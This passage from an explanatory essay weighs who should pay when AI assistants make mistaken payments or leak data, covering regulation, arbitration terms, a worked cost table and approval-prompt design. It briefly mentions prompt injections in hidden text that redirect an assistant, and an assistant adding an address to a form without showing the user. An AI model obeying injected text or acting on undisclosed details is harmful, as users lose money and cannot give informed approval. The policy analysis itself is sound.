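China's March 2026 restrictions on OpenClaw limit harm before it happens, but state bodies and banks lose whatever useful work their employees could have done with it. The restrictions don't help a private user recover a lost deposit. Australia's cyber security agency also led joint international guidance in 2026, but guidance doesn't determine who pays for an assistant's mistake.

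Privacy regulators have more direct power over the companies. In the EU, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for the most serious violations. Reuters notes that Meta's broad interpretation of users' permissions has led to large fines before. A fine can make a company change a permission screen for everyone, which no single refund would do, but the money doesn't go to the person whose messages leaked.

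### Whether liability makes companies more careful

According to Reuters, Mark Zuckerberg has argued that companies already have reasons to build safe products, because they want to keep consumers' trust and avoid legal risk. Terms that make users responsible weaken the legal incentive. US users of Link also agree to individual arbitration and give up class actions against Stripe. Few people would go through arbitration over $60, even if thousands had lost the same amount.

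Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant makes 100,000 mistaken payments a year, averaging $60 each, for a total loss of $6 million. A better check would prevent half of these payments and cost the company $2 million a year.

| Share of losses the company refunds | What the check saves the company | Does the check pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No |
| Half | $1.5 million | No |
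| All | $3 million | Yes |

The check saves users and the company a combined $3 million in every row, so it is worth building. But the company has a direct financial reason to build the check only if it refunds more than two-thirds of the losses. If it refunds less, concern for its reputation could still motivate it. However, the early mishaps haven't obviously driven users away. Reuters reports that Muse has passed 10 million downloads and that about a quarter of people with accounts return each day.

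Liability can also encourage the wrong safeguard. If a company pays only for actions the user didn't approve, its cheapest protection is to add another approval prompt. Anthropic's study found that most people accept even a dangerous command, so the prompt might shift the loss to the user without preventing it. Meta's more prominent warning about malicious sites may stop some users from clicking "allow", but it also makes those who do click easier to blame.

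One way to avoid this is to count an approval only if the prompt showed the facts that mattered. A user who saw the restaurant's name, the date and the $60 charge would be responsible for choosing the wrong evening, but not for an address that the assistant added to the form without showing her. Companies would then have a reason to improve their prompts rather than add more.

The case for making the company pay for harm from prompt injections is strong, because it can improve the model and its isolation, while the user can't see the hidden text. But full liability might lead a company to raise its prices, refuse to book at small restaurants it can't verify, or remove payments altogether. It would also attract false claims from people who regret a purchase, and telling these from real ones would require reliable logs.

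OpenClaw is harder to fit into such a scheme. Its owner may have chosen the model, installed a stranger's add-on and turned off the sandbox, so several people could share the blame. The foundation gives the program away, so making it pay for every loss might end the project. If nobody else pays, the owner bears the loss, which gives her a reason to limit what she connects to the program but doesn't help her guests.
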